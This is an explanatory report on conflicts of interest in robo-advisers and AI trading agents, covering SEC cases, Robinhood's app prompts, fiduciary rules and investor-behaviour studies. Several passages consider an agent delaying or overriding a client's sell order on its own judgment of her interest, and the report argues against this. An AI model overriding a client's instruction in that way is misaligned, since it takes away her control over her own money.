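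Several of Fein's complaints have held up, however. Thin questionnaires were still in use in 2021, and more than half of the firms examiners inspected had contract terms that limited their liability and might be inconsistent with fiduciary duty. Fein had also criticised robo-advisers for reserving the right to change their contracts without telling clients. Betterment's contract allowed this until 2023, and the SEC found that the company had breached its fiduciary duty by making important changes without notice. Under one of those changes, made in 2018, Betterment would not be liable for failing to harvest a particular loss.

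Ji had recommended that regulators worry less about the quality of automated advice and more about conflicts of interest. The inspections suggest that regulators needed to watch both, and they have continued to do so. The law firm Dorsey (2025) reported that the SEC's examiners planned to check in 2026 whether automated advice was consistent with firms' legal obligations. *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026) reported that the examiners would scrutinise conflicts over fees in 2027.

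Almost every American service that Morningstar reviewed offered some human advice, which partly answers the complaint that a frightened client will have nobody to talk to. But a service that advertises human help may not offer it to every client. In 2021 examiners found firms that let clients speak to an adviser only if their accounts were large enough, and others that offered only technical support and general customer service. Staff at the second kind of firm could help Ana reset her password on the day shares fell, but could not advise her on whether to sell.

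## Which conflicts of interest have been documented in automated advice?

The company that owns advice software decides what it recommends, and that company has to make money. Automated advice can still look impartial in a way that human advice rarely does, because software has no sales target, bonus or manager to please, as a human adviser may.

### How an owner's interest enters the code

The simplest conflict of interest comes from the list of funds a robo-adviser chooses from, which its owner has approved. If the owner also manages some of those funds, it earns a fee whenever a client holds one. The algorithm may compare every fund on the list fairly and still give a biased result if the list leaves out a cheaper fund.

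The owner can also require every portfolio to hold some cash and deposit it with a bank in the same group. The bank lends the money at a higher interest rate than it pays the client.

Order routing is harder for clients to see. Market makers, firms that stand ready to buy and sell shares, pay some brokers to send them customers' orders. This practice, known as payment for order flow, gives a broker a reason to favour the market maker that pays it most over the one that offers customers the best price. A customer who sells 500 shares for a cent less per share than she could have got loses $5 and will probably never know, but such losses add up over millions of orders. The SEC found that inferior prices had cost Robinhood's customers $34.1 million. Robinhood settled the case without admitting or denying the finding.

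Many new investors keep a platform's default settings, so the platform's owner can also profit by choosing defaults that earn it more, even if clients can change them.

An app can also influence customers' instructions by prompting them to trade. If Ana's app sent her an alarming notification about her shares and she typed "sell everything" a minute later, the order would be hers, but the firm would have helped cause it. If the firm earns money on trades, it could be serving its own interests even while following her order exactly.

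### Schwab's cash

The fullest example of a built-in conflict is Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, the robo-adviser that Charles Schwab launched in 2015. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab swept the cash in clients' portfolios to its affiliated bank, lent it out, and kept the difference between the interest it earned on the loans and the interest it paid clients.

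Schwab gave clients a different explanation for the cash. In its disclosures from March 2015 to November 2018, it attributed the amount to a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" and said that the service would seek optimal returns. It also advertised "no hidden fees" (ThinkAdvisor, 2022).

An example with invented figures shows how cash can work like a fee. Suppose a client has $100,000 in her account, with 10% of it in cash that earns 3.6 percentage points less than the market rate. She loses $360 a year in interest, which does not appear on her statement. The median American robo-adviser fee of 0.25% would appear there, but it would cost her only $250. If the service held 30% of her money in cash, the top of Schwab's range when its service launched, she would lose $1,080 at the same gap in rates.

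The sum excludes the extra returns clients might have earned if the cash had been invested in shares or bonds. Schwab's own data showed that, under most market conditions, the cash would cause clients to make less money while taking the same amount of risk, although the usual defence of holding cash is that it makes a portfolio safer. Gurbir Grewal, the SEC's director of enforcement, said the amount of cash was "decided by how much money the company wanted to make".

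In June 2022 three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay harmed clients $187 million, consisting of about $52 million in repaid gains and interest and a $135 million civil penalty. They also agreed to hire an independent consultant to review how they described and advertised the service, but neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings. Charles Schwab's *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC Related to 2015-2018 Disclosures* (2022) described the matter as one of "historic disclosures" that the company had addressed years earlier.

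The SEC charged Schwab with misleading its clients, a narrower charge than holding too much cash. Six days before the settlement, a federal judge in California had dismissed a class action making that broader complaint, according to ThinkAdvisor. A firm may own a bank and recommend cash, but disclosing the bank's profits would not have satisfied the duty of loyalty, because an adviser must also reasonably believe that its advice is in the client's best interest. That would be hard to believe here, since the firm's own analysis showed that the cash allocation would usually leave clients worse off for the same risk.

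### Conflicts, false statements and errors

The SEC has brought several other cases against automated advisers, but only some of them involved advice that favoured the owner.

| Firm | What went wrong | Kind of failure | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthfront, 2018 | It said it would monitor accounts for trades that could spoil a tax benefit, and did not. | False statement | $250,000 |
| Hedgeable, 2018 | It compared a small group of its accounts, which had above-average returns, with figures for rivals that did not come from their actual trading models. | Misleading advertising | $80,000 |
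| Wahed, 2022 | It launched its own fund with clients' money and did not tell them about the conflict beforehand. It also advertised funds that did not exist. | Conflict of interest and false statements | $300,000 |
| Schwab, 2022 | It hid the cost of cash that earned money for its bank. | Conflict of interest and misleading statements | $135 million, plus $52 million in repaid gains and interest |
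| Betterment, 2023 | Faulty code and undisclosed limits reduced clients' tax savings. | Errors and misleading statements | $9 million |

The SEC (2018) described the Wealthfront and Hedgeable cases as its first enforcement actions against robo-advisers. Wealthfront, which managed more than $11 billion, told clients of its tax-loss harvesting service that it would watch for "wash sales", the quick repurchases that can cost an investor the tax benefit. It did not, and over more than three years wash sales occurred in at least 31% of the accounts that used the service.

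Wealthfront may have profited from its false claim by attracting clients. But nobody had designed the software to choose investments that paid Wealthfront more. The conflict of interest arose when the firm was selling the service, and it put clients who read only the advertisement at risk.

Hedgeable was much smaller, with about $81 million under management. It published comparisons of its clients' returns with those of two competitors, but it included less than 4% of its client accounts, and those had done better than average. It also did not base the competitors' figures on the models they actually used. This too misrepresented the service but did not bias the advice.

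The SEC (2022) found that Wahed, which offers investments that comply with Islamic law, used clients' assets to seed its own exchange-traded fund in July 2019. This was a conflict of interest because it spared Wahed from having to persuade outside investors to provide the money the fund needed to start. *SEC Charges Wahed Invest With Misleading Clients* (2022) put the amount at about $13 million and reported that shares in the new fund replaced the shares in several clients' portfolios. Wahed did not email clients about the change until August. The fund may have suited some of them, but as in the *Capital Gains* case, clients were entitled to know what the adviser stood to gain.

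Wahed had also promised to rebalance accounts periodically but had not done so, which looks more like poor service than disloyalty. The SEC took action against the firm again in 2024, this time over an advertisement that featured a professional footballer as an investor. The player was not a client and had received about $500,000 of stock in Wahed's parent company, according to ThinkAdvisor (2024). The SEC considered his stake a material conflict of interest, but it affected an endorsement and did not involve the software.

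Betterment's coding errors are a different kind of case, because it is hard to see how the company would have profited from switching off a service that its clients wanted. The average loss was also small, at roughly $160 in potential tax benefits per affected account. Yet Betterment's penalty, which the SEC (2023) said would go to affected clients, was thirty times as large as Wahed's, so the size of a penalty is a poor guide to how disloyal a firm has been.

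The two failures need different remedies. Better testing might have caught Betterment's errors, but it would not have helped Schwab's clients if the software was allocating cash as the company intended. To find that kind of conflict, an examiner has to ask why the firm chose the setting and who earns money from it.

Staff who work alongside an algorithm can also introduce a conflict of interest. In September 2026 Zoe Financial, which matches people with human advisers, agreed to pay $450,000 over an undisclosed conflict in its referrals. Almazora (2026) reported in *SEC fines Zoe Financial $450K over undisclosed referral conflict* that the SEC found the company's salespeople often went beyond the matching algorithm when they recommended advisers. Some customers may have believed that the algorithm had chosen their adviser when a salesperson had.

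### Robinhood's prompts to trade

Robinhood is a broker whose software can influence customers even though they mostly choose their own trades. The Massachusetts Securities Division's *Administrative Complaint* (2020), filed in December, accused the company of using its app to encourage trading. Robinhood charged no commission and earned money from payment for order flow, so the complaint concluded that more trades meant more revenue.

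The complaint described several features of the app:

- Digital confetti fell down the screen after a customer traded.
- Lists showed the most popular shares on Robinhood and those whose prices had moved most.
- Notifications sent customers who had not yet traded to those lists. One began, "Choosing stocks is hard."
- Customers could move up a waiting list for a new cash service by tapping a picture of a debit card up to 1,000 times a day.

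The regulator compared the lists to a broker handing a customer a list of shares, acting surprised when she bought one, and then denying that he recommended anything. The comparison illustrates a weakness in the rules on unsolicited orders. A broker owes a customer much less when a trade was her own idea, but an app can give her the idea without recommending a particular trade.

The evidence that the prompts changed customers' behaviour was weaker. The regulator alleged that at least 670 customers with little or no investment experience had averaged five or more trades a day, and that one with no experience had made more than 12,700 trades in just over six months. But even if all 670 lived in Massachusetts, they would represent only about one in 730 of Robinhood's 486,598 accounts there, and some might have traded heavily on any platform.

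A better test would compare customers who received a notification with similar customers who did not. It could also detect a smaller effect on ordinary customers. A few extra trades a year from each of them might earn a broker more than the extreme traders did, and no single account would look unusual.

Unlike most states, Massachusetts required brokers to act as fiduciaries when they gave investment advice or recommendations. It had adopted this rule in March 2020, and the complaint accused Robinhood of breaking it. Robinhood sued in 2021 to stop the case. In August 2023, the state's highest court ruled in *Robinhood Financial LLC v. Secretary of the Commonwealth* (Justia) that the regulator had the authority to make the rule, which let the case go ahead.

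The parties settled five months later. Under the Massachusetts Securities Division's *Consent Order* (2024), Robinhood paid a $7.5 million fine. It also agreed not to use confetti or other celebrations tied to how often customers in the state trade, notifications that promote particular lists, or features that mimic games of chance. It had already dropped many of these practices, including the confetti in March 2021.

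Only part of the fine was for the prompts. It also covered outages that stopped customers from trading, poor checks on who could trade options, and a data breach that exposed the contact details of about 117,000 people in Massachusetts. Robinhood admitted the facts about the breach but neither admitted nor denied those about the prompts.

The settlement also left out the original accusation that Robinhood had broken the fiduciary rule. The regulator instead relied on a general duty to observe high standards of commercial honour, and on a failure to supervise. Robinhood stressed that the order did not find that the app's features had broken the rules or "negatively influenced customer behavior", according to a statement quoted in InvestmentNews' *Robinhood to pay $7.5M to settle Massachusetts charges*. Robinhood was right that the order made no such finding, but the restrictions on its app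 are still binding.

The order did not ban Robinhood's notifications about changes in the value of shares customers owned. If Ana held her shares there, the app could still alert her on the day they fell. She might want that information, and a firm that withheld it could be accused of hiding her losses. But a broker that earns money when she trades would choose when to send the alert and how to word it.

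### The rule the SEC withdrew

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule for brokers and investment advisers that used predictive data analytics, including AI, in their dealings with investors. It would have applied to both Schwab's cash allocations and Robinhood's notifications. According to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025), the rule was meant to stop firms from using such technology to influence investors' behaviour in ways that benefited the firm at the investor's expense.

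Under a rule proposal that the SEC later withdrew, a firm would have had to evaluate its technology for conflicts of interest and eliminate, or neutralise the effect of, any that put its interest ahead of the investor's (Swan and Appelman, 2025, *SEC Withdraws 14 Pending Rule Proposals*). Telling investors about the conflict would not have been enough.

Suppose a firm's software sets the share of cash in a portfolio partly by how much the firm's bank will earn. The firm could eliminate the conflict by moving clients' cash to an outside bank that pays it nothing. It could neutralise the effect by removing the bank's earnings from the calculation and checking that the software recommends the same amount of cash as it would for a firm with no bank. A firm that runs a trading app might test whether its notifications lead customers to trade more, and withdraw those that do so at the customers'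 expense.

There was a good argument for going beyond disclosure. A client who accepts a disclosure document when she opens her account is unlikely to connect it with a prompt she receives three years later, chosen because of how she reacted to earlier prompts. Software can also change what it shows each client from one day to the next, so a general warning would give her little information about the message on her screen.

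Industry groups objected to the rule's breadth. *SEC Withdraws Several Proposed Regulations* quotes its definition of covered technology, which included any "algorithm, model, correlation matrix, or similar method or process" used for certain purposes. A correlation matrix is a table showing how closely the prices of different investments move together, and advisers used these tables long before they used AI. A firm might have had to examine and document ordinary calculations that could not be used to exploit anyone.

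The Insured Retirement Institute, an industry group, argued that the proposal would impose "broad and prescriptive compliance burdens" and might chill innovation, according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*. The complaint about breadth is persuasive, but it justifies narrowing the rule more than abandoning it. The SEC could have limited the requirement to software that recommends investments, sets defaults or prompts customers to act. The full rule never took effect, so nobody can say how much innovation it would have prevented.

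The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others. *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) states that the SEC does not intend to issue a final version and would have to propose a new rule to regulate the matter in future.

Registered advisers still owe their clients a fiduciary duty, and the SEC could bring another case like Schwab's without a new rule. The withdrawal matters more for brokers. Regulation Best Interest requires them to address conflicts when they recommend a trade or strategy, but it may not cover a prompt that isn't a recommendation.

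### M1's free adviser

M1, an American investing platform, launched an AI adviser, M1 Advisor, on 6 October 2026. The firm discloses its conflicts of interest in detail but still keeps them. Cohen (2026) reports in *M1 Advisor bets AI can serve clients wealth managers turn away* that the service will charge no advisory fee until 2028 and has no minimum account size. M1 charges $3 a month for its platform, but waives this fee for clients who hold at least $10,000 with it for a day in each billing cycle.

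To use the adviser, clients must have an account with M1 Finance, a broker in the same group. M1 Advisory Services' *Investment Advisory Agreement* (2026) lists how that broker makes money:

| Source of revenue | How it works | What it could reward |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for order flow | Market makers pay the broker for customers' orders. | More trades |
| Securities lending | The broker earns money by lending out shares. | Holding shares that other investors want to borrow |
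| Uninvested and swept cash | The broker can earn money on clients' cash. B2 Bank, which is also affiliated, receives some of the deposits. | Holding more cash |
| Margin interest | Clients pay interest when they borrow to invest. | More borrowing |

The agreement states that requiring clients to use the broker creates a conflict of interest, and that clients may earn less interest on their cash than they could elsewhere. As safeguards, it says that M1's advisory company receives none of the broker's revenue and that the company's policies require recommendations in the client's best interest, whatever its affiliates earn. M1 Advisor also cannot trade or move money, so clients decide whether to act on its recommendations.

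The separation between the two companies is only partly reassuring, because they have the same parent. A group that gives away its advice has to cover the cost some other way, and the broker's revenue is an obvious source. M1 therefore has an incentive to favor the broker, as would any adviser whose owner also runs a broker or a bank, but this does not show that its recommendations are biased.

M1's incentives could also be the opposite of those at a firm that charges a percentage of clients' assets. At the median fee, such a firm would earn $850 a year from Ana's account. If she sold everything and left her $340,000 in cash with a group that made one percentage point on it, the group would earn $3,400 a year, four times as much.

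### Does disclosure work?

American law relies heavily on disclosure and requires advisers to give retail clients a short summary of their services and conflicts. M1 Advisory Services' *Form CRS Customer Relationship Summary* (2026) states that the affiliated broker earns revenue from "direct and indirect brokerage-related costs", but it does not mention order flow, securities lending or swept cash. Clients have to read the much longer agreement to learn about those.

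Even a client who understands a disclosure may not know what to do with it. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people who had seen a jar of coins only briefly estimated its value with help from advisers who had looked at it closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. Those paid for high estimates exaggerated more when their conflict was disclosed, suggesting about $24 on average instead of about $20. The people they advised discounted the suggestions, but not by enough to offset the increase.

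Later experiments by Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that disclosing a conflict of interest could make people trust advice less and yet follow it more. One reason was that someone who turns down advice after hearing about a conflict may seem to be accusing the adviser of bias. People felt less of this pressure when they could decide in private.

These experiments used human advisers, so the results may not carry over to software. Ana would probably feel less awkward ignoring an app than refusing an adviser in person. An algorithm also cannot feel that disclosing a conflict excuses it from being fair, although the people who decide how much cash it holds could. The client still has to work out how far to discount the advice.

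Disclosure helps regulators more than it helps clients. The SEC could act against Schwab because it could compare what the firm told clients with its internal analysis. Even if few clients read the disclosures, requiring firms to describe conflicts accurately gives them a reason to remove those that would be embarrassing to explain, and makes it easier to punish firms that lie.

Disclosures might help clients more if they gave a dollar figure just before a decision. "We may earn revenue on your cash" could mean $3 or $3,000. An app has a client's balance and the rate it pays, so it could show that her $10,000 in cash will earn $360 a year less than it would at the market rate, and offer to move it. If she asked whether to sell everything, the same screen could show what the firm would earn if she sold and if she didn't.

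## Do people end up better off when advice is loyal or automated?

Removing a conflict of interest makes advice more loyal, but the client benefits only if the advice is sound and she follows it. Economists have used records from brokers, banks and insurers to study how often that happens. Their findings are also relevant to whether an agent should trust its view of Ana's interest over her own.

### The cost of frequent trading

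The best-known evidence that investors do badly when they act on their own ideas is Barber and Odean's *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (2000), which examined 66,465 households with accounts at a large discount broker between 1991 and 1996. The market returned 17.9% a year and the average household earned 16.4%, but the households that traded most earned 11.4%. At those rates, $100,000 would have grown over six years to about $269,000 in the market, $249,000 for the average household and $191,000 for the most active traders.

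Barber and Odean found that the average household replaced three-quarters of its portfolio each year, and they think overconfidence can explain this. Every trade has a cost, so an investor who swaps one share for another gains only if the new share outperforms the old one by more than that cost.

The study's main weakness is that households chose how much to trade, so the most active may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their returns. It also covers only six years, in which share prices rose strongly. Still, a gap of 6.5 percentage points a year is hard to dismiss. It gives an agent good reason to question a customer's fortieth trade of the month, but much less reason to question Ana's plan to make one trade and stop.

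### What happened after panic sales

In *When Do Investors Freak Out?*, Elkind, Kaminski and colleagues (2021) studied sales that look more like Ana's, using monthly records from 2003 to 2015 for 298,556 households at one of the largest American brokerages. They counted a panic sale when a household's risky assets fell by at least 90% in a month and its net sales were at least half of what those assets had been worth.

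About 9% of households made at least one such sale, and four-fifths of those did so only once. Roughly one active household in 1,000 sold in an ordinary month, compared with about three in 1,000 in October 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed.

| What the household did next | Panic sales | Share of all panic sales |
|---|---|---|
| Returned to risky assets within 5 months | 14,697 | 40% |
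| Returned after 6 to 10 months | 3,285 | 9% |
| Returned later | 7,149 | 20% |
| Had not returned by the end of 2015 | 11,243 | 31% |

The last figure could be too high, because someone who sold in November 2015 had only a few weeks to return before the records ended. It could also be too low, because the sample includes only accounts still active at the end of 2015, which leaves out people who sold everything and closed their accounts.

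Whether selling was a mistake depended heavily on when people sold and how long they stayed out of the market. Elkind and colleagues calculated what sellers would have earned by keeping their portfolios. People who sold at the start of the 2007–09 crisis and stayed out for 15 months avoided a further loss of 17%, which would be $30,600 on Ana's $180,000 of shares. Those who stayed out for more than 34 months missed the recovery and would have done better by holding. Selling after the crisis usually cost people money because prices kept rising.

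An agent might therefore help Ana more by asking when she plans to buy again than by arguing about whether to sell, because the risk she takes by selling depends on whether she has picked a date to return.

Investors who had rated their own experience as excellent were twice as common among people who sold in a crisis as among all investors, and people aged 60 to 64 were about 1.3 times as common. Experienced investors may panic more than they expect to, or some may have had good reasons to sell. We can't tell from the records, which show trades but not motives. Ana's order would count as a panic sale even if she needed the money for her sister's half of the house.

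Elkind and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict panic sales a month ahead, using each household's demographics and trading history along with market conditions. It correctly classified 69.5% of the months that came before a panic sale and 81.5% of the others. But panic sales followed only 0.131% of the monthly records, so only about one warning in 200 would be right. In a million records, the network would catch about 910 of 1,310 panic sales and raise about 185,000 false alarms.

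At most, a firm could use such warnings to send a short message about past market falls, which would go to almost a fifth of its customers every month. An agent that has already received Ana's order doesn't have to predict whether she wants to sell. It would still need to predict whether she will regret selling, and the network never learned to do that because the brokerage had no record of regret.

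### Advisers who followed their own bad advice

Financial advisers might correct their clients' mistakes because they aren't afraid for their own savings. *The Market for Financial Advice* (Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar, 2012) tested whether they do by sending trained auditors to meet advisers, posing as clients with different portfolios. Some auditors appeared to be chasing recent returns, a habit that can earn an adviser money. Others held low-fee index funds, which leave an adviser little to gain.

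The advisers encouraged auditors who were chasing returns. They also recommended actively managed funds with higher fees, even to auditors who arrived with a well-diversified, low-fee portfolio. The study shows what advisers recommended to people they had just met, but not how they treat long-standing clients or how the recommendations turned out. It also cannot show whether the advisers believed their own advice.

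The best evidence on that question comes from advisers' own investment accounts. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2018) uses records from two Canadian firms for 1999 to 2013, covering 488,263 clients and the personal portfolios of 3,276 advisers. If the advisers had been recommending poor funds only to earn commissions, they should have put their own money in better ones.

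| | Clients | Advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual fund fee | 2.36% | 2.43% |
| Share of money in passive funds | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Annual turnover outside retirement accounts | 34% | 52% |
| Annual return after all fees and commissions, compared with passive benchmarks | About −3 percentage points | About −3 percentage points |

The advisers bought much the same funds for themselves as their clients held, often in the same month, and traded more. The average adviser would have earned more by copying the clients. Before fees, neither group's returns differed reliably from the benchmarks, so most of the shortfall came from fund fees. On the average client account of about 55,000 Canadian dollars, a shortfall of three percentage points is roughly 1,650 dollars a year.

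Linnainmaa and colleagues found that advisers kept chasing returns and paying high fees on their own investments after they left the industry and no longer had clients. This suggests that they had not held expensive funds just to persuade clients to do the same. They seem to have believed in the bad advice they gave, so a rule against conflicts of interest would have done little to improve it.

The study covers only two firms, whose advisers sold mutual funds and owed no fiduciary duty under Canadian law. Linnainmaa and colleagues do not rule out that conflicts matter more elsewhere, or that some firms profit by hiring people who sincerely believe in expensive funds. The comparison with benchmarks also does not show how clients would have done without an adviser.

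Conflicts of interest clearly matter for some products. Egan, Ge and Tang's *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* examined American sales of variable annuities, retirement products for which insurers paid brokers commissions ranging from nothing to more than 10% of the customer's money. Brokers earned more for selling annuities with higher expenses and more complaints. Sales were roughly four times as sensitive to brokers' financial interests as to investors'. That pattern is hard to explain by honest mistakes alone, though we can't tell from sales figures what any individual broker believed.

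An automated manager with no conflict of interest could also be wrong about when people should hold shares, and a mistaken belief built into one company's software could affect every client at once. The Canadian advisers at least differed from one another. Clients of advisers with the worst personal results earned 1.6 percentage points a year less than clients of those with the best.

### What fiduciary rules changed

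American states have differed on whether brokers owe their customers a fiduciary duty under common law, the law set by court decisions. Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2025), in *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, used these differences to estimate the duty's effects. They studied individual sales of deferred annuities, contracts in which a customer pays an insurer now and can receive an income later.

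The fiduciary duty raised risk-adjusted returns by 0.25 percentage points a year. On $100,000 that would otherwise have grown at 5% a year, that adds about $3,900 after ten years. The duty also reduced the entry of affected firms by 16%. This gives some support to critics of fiduciary rules, who often warn that compliance costs will drive firms away and leave some people without advice.

Firms might leave because the duty raises their fixed costs, such as lawyers and record-keeping, or because it makes bad advice more expensive to give. Higher fixed costs could drive out good and bad firms alike, while a higher cost of bad advice mostly hurts the firms that give it. Bhattacharya and colleagues built a model to separate the two effects and found that both mattered. In their simulations, advice kept improving as the duty became stricter.

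The simulations are less certain than the measured effect because they depend on the model correctly predicting how firms would respond to untried rules. The results also come from a single type of product and may not apply to managing a whole portfolio. The improvement in returns is an average among people who bought annuities, so it excludes anyone who ended up with no adviser.

The study supports holding advisers to a duty of loyalty and care. It does not test whether they should disobey clients. The duty required an adviser to recommend a better annuity, but the customer could still refuse it.

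### Free advice that few people followed

Customers often refuse good advice. In *Is Unbiased Financial Advice to Retail Investors Sufficient?*, Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues (2012) worked with one of Germany's largest brokerages to see what happened when it offered good advice for free. According to LeCompte, in *Impact of Free, Unbiased Investing Advice*, the study ran from May 2009 to March 2010 and the brokerage made the offer to 8,195 customers. It chose them at random, emailed them, and telephoned those who did not respond.

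The advice came from a portfolio optimiser that earned no commission on its recommendations. Following it would have spread customers' money more widely, for example by cutting the average share of German stocks from 52% to 31%. Only about 5% of customers accepted the offer. *Good Financial Advice* (2011), the team's summary, reports that most of those who accepted followed none of the recommendations. More than a third acted against them, buying securities that weren't recommended or selling ones they had been advised to keep.

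The customers who accepted tended to be older, richer and more financially sophisticated than those who did not. People with the worst past results were less likely to accept, although they had the most to gain. The few who followed the advice ended up with more efficient portfolios, meaning less risk for the return they could expect.

Because the brokerage chose customers at random, the low acceptance rate is a reliable guide to how its active customers respond to such an offer. Some may have declined because following the advice fully meant replacing 75% of the average portfolio, which seemed like too much work. But an aversion to trading is unlikely to fully explain the low rate, since these customers were already replacing about 70% of their portfolios each year. The benefit to those who followed the advice is less certain, because they chose to follow it and the study tracked them for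 only about ten months.

A discretionary account already solves much of the problem of people ignoring good advice, and it does so with the client's permission. This weakens one argument someone might make for overriding clients, that good advice is wasted if people can ignore it.

### Who gains from a robo-adviser?

Several studies have compared investors' portfolios before and after they started using automated advice. D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019) studied a tool that built portfolios around investors' existing holdings and preferences in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*. Investors who had been poorly diversified (those with fewer than five stocks, in the 2018 working paper) added stocks, and their portfolios became less volatile and earned better returns. Investors who were already well diversified held fewer stocks than before.

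People who adopted the tool were already trading more and earning better risk-adjusted returns before they adopted it than people who did not. A firm that compared users with non-users would therefore attribute some of this existing difference to its software. Comparing the same people before and after adoption avoids that error, but people who sign up may have just decided to take investing more seriously and might have improved without the tool.

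*The Diversification and Welfare Effects of Robo-advising* (Rossi and Utkus, 2024) studied people who had managed their own investments before joining a large American robo-adviser. The service moved them into index funds, lowered their fees and reduced their preference for domestic shares. It also raised their Sharpe ratios and reduced the time they spent on their investments. Those who gained most had previously held few shares or index funds and been poorly diversified. Rossi's earlier paper, *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?*, found large gains among people who had little investment experience, held a lot of cash, traded heavily or owned expensive active funds.

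The Sharpe ratio measures how much return an investor gets for the risk she takes:

*Sharpe ratio* = (return − return on a safe investment) / volatility

Suppose shares earn five percentage points more than cash, with a volatility of 16%. If Ana held 60% in shares and the rest in cash, her excess return would be 3% and her volatility 9.6%, a ratio of about 0.31. If she held 30% in shares, both figures would halve and the ratio would stay the same. A higher ratio can be a sign that software has chosen a better mix of shares or cut its client's costs, but it doesn't show how much of her money Ana should hold in shares, which is what she and her manager disagree about.

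Automated advice changes how much risk people take. Loos, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robo-advisers and Investor Behavior*, followed 11,145 people who joined a German online bank's robo-adviser between 2014 and 2017. About 40% were existing customers, so the bank had records of how they had invested before. After they joined, the share of their portfolios in risky assets rose by 9.5 percentage points, from an average of 44.6%. They also held more index funds, diversified better and bought more often.

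People might have joined because they already wanted to take more risk. To check, Loos and colleagues used marketing campaigns in which the bank contacted customers at randomly chosen times. If this explained the results, the effects should have been weaker among customers who joined soon after the bank contacted them, because the bank had largely determined when they joined, but the effects were at least as strong. This makes the software a more likely cause, although every customer still chose whether to join.

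It is harder to judge whether the extra risk was good for them. With another 9.5 percentage points in shares, a $400,000 account would lose a further $9,500 if shares fell by 25%. The robo-adviser's questions covered only how much clients would invest, how often, for how long and at what level of risk, not their debts or other savings. More risk was probably better for a young saver who had left everything in cash, but someone about to buy a house might have been better off without it.

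Evidence on AI agents that trade for ordinary customers is at a much earlier stage. *Robinhood's AI Agents Won't Help You Beat the Market* (2026), a commentary, was published by Advisor Perspectives within weeks of Robinhood opening its agents to all customers. It supports the prediction in its title by noting that most people who actively trade individual stocks lose money or do worse than the market.

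Customers' early returns will be a weak test of that prediction. Over two months, a share portfolio with 16% annual volatility commonly moves about 6.5% up or down, while an agent skilled enough to add three percentage points a year would add only half a point. Measuring whether customers trade more often after they start using an agent, and how much the extra trades cost them, would be a quicker and more reliable test.

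### From the average client to Ana

These findings add to the evidence that people make predictable mistakes with money, but most of the findings are averages. Suppose an agent delays sales for 100 clients after a market fall, leaving 70 of them $5,000 better off and 30 of them $8,000 worse off. The average gain is $1,100, so researchers would correctly report that the delays helped. The 30 clients who ended up worse off would still have been right to object, and the agent could not have identified them from the average.

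The problem is smaller when a change helps nearly everyone for the same reason, such as lowering fees or spreading money across many companies instead of three. Much of the measured benefit of robo-advice comes from changes like these, which an agent can recommend confidently without knowing much about the person.

How much risk to take depends far more on the client, and returns only partly measure her interest. If the agent delayed Ana's sale and shares rose by 5%, her account would show a $9,000 gain. A researcher with only the brokerage's records would count her among the clients the agent had helped, even if she had lost the house.

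## Who owes a duty when an AI agent trades for a customer?

Ana would know whom to blame if a human adviser handled her sale badly, but with an AI agent she would have to choose between the broker that holds her account, the company that built the language model, and herself, because she switched the agent on. Two American products announced a week apart in autumn 2026 divide that responsibility in opposite ways.

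### An adviser that cannot trade and a trader that does not advise

M1 Advisor, the free service from the investing platform M1, answers questions using a client's holdings, cash and purchase prices. The company behind it is an SEC-registered investment adviser and accepts a fiduciary duty. M1 Advisor uses models from several suppliers, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, but M1's founder, Brian Barnes, told Cohen, "We're the fiduciary, whichever model is underneath." Ana could complain without first working out which model had misled her.

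Barnes also said that M1's contract does not ask clients to give up their rights under the securities laws or to release M1 from liability for gross negligence or material breach. By his account, M1 is responsible for bad advice but not for a fall in the market. His statement does not make clear how the contract treats an ordinary careless mistake.

Cohen reports from M1's regulatory filings that the advisory company has 14 employees, none of whom advise clients, and that nobody reviews accounts client by client. M1 tells clients to verify any fact that matters to an investment decision, which is odd for a fiduciary because many clients will have come to it for knowledge they lack. The service also covers less than clients might expect from talking to it. Ana could link her outside accounts, but M1's recommendations about securities would cover only those held on its own platform. M1 describes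 what it tells clients about moving retirement savings between plans as educational, although Ana is 61 and such a move could be the biggest financial decision she has left.

In May 2026, Robinhood, which started as a trading platform, began letting customers connect AI agents they already used elsewhere. Customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for these agents by early July, according to The Information, and over 150,000 by late September. Robinhood (2026) then announced Robinhood Agents, which puts an agent inside its own app. Roberts reported that all of the firm's customers would get it that week, but Robinhood said in its announcement that it was "coming soon" to eligible customers in the United States.

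A Robinhood customer names her agent, picks a model and puts money into a separate account, the only one the agent can trade in. She approves each trade unless she turns that setting off. Robinhood also plans a feature called Loops, which would let an agent repeat a strategy around the clock.

| | M1 Advisor | Robinhood Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Size | M1's advisory company reported 11,400 accounts holding $1.48 billion just before the launch. | Customers had opened over 150,000 accounts for outside agents before the in-app version. |
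| Power over money | It recommends, and the client places any trade. | It trades in a dedicated account. |
| Approval | The client has to act each time. | On by default, but the customer can turn it off. |
| Duty the firm accepts | Fiduciary duty as an adviser. | None as an adviser. It remains a registered broker. |
| If the agent gets it wrong | Barnes says clients have the same remedies as with any SEC-registered adviser. | The customer bears the risk of the agent's orders. |

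The last row of Robinhood's column comes from the disclosures on its product page, *Put institutional power to work*. The firm says there that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents.

The product with more power therefore comes with the weaker duty, whereas fiduciary law normally places the heaviest duties on people who can act without asking. The firms' choices still make commercial sense. If an adviser lets its software trade, each bad trade could be a breach of duty, so the adviser has a reason to offer only recommendations.

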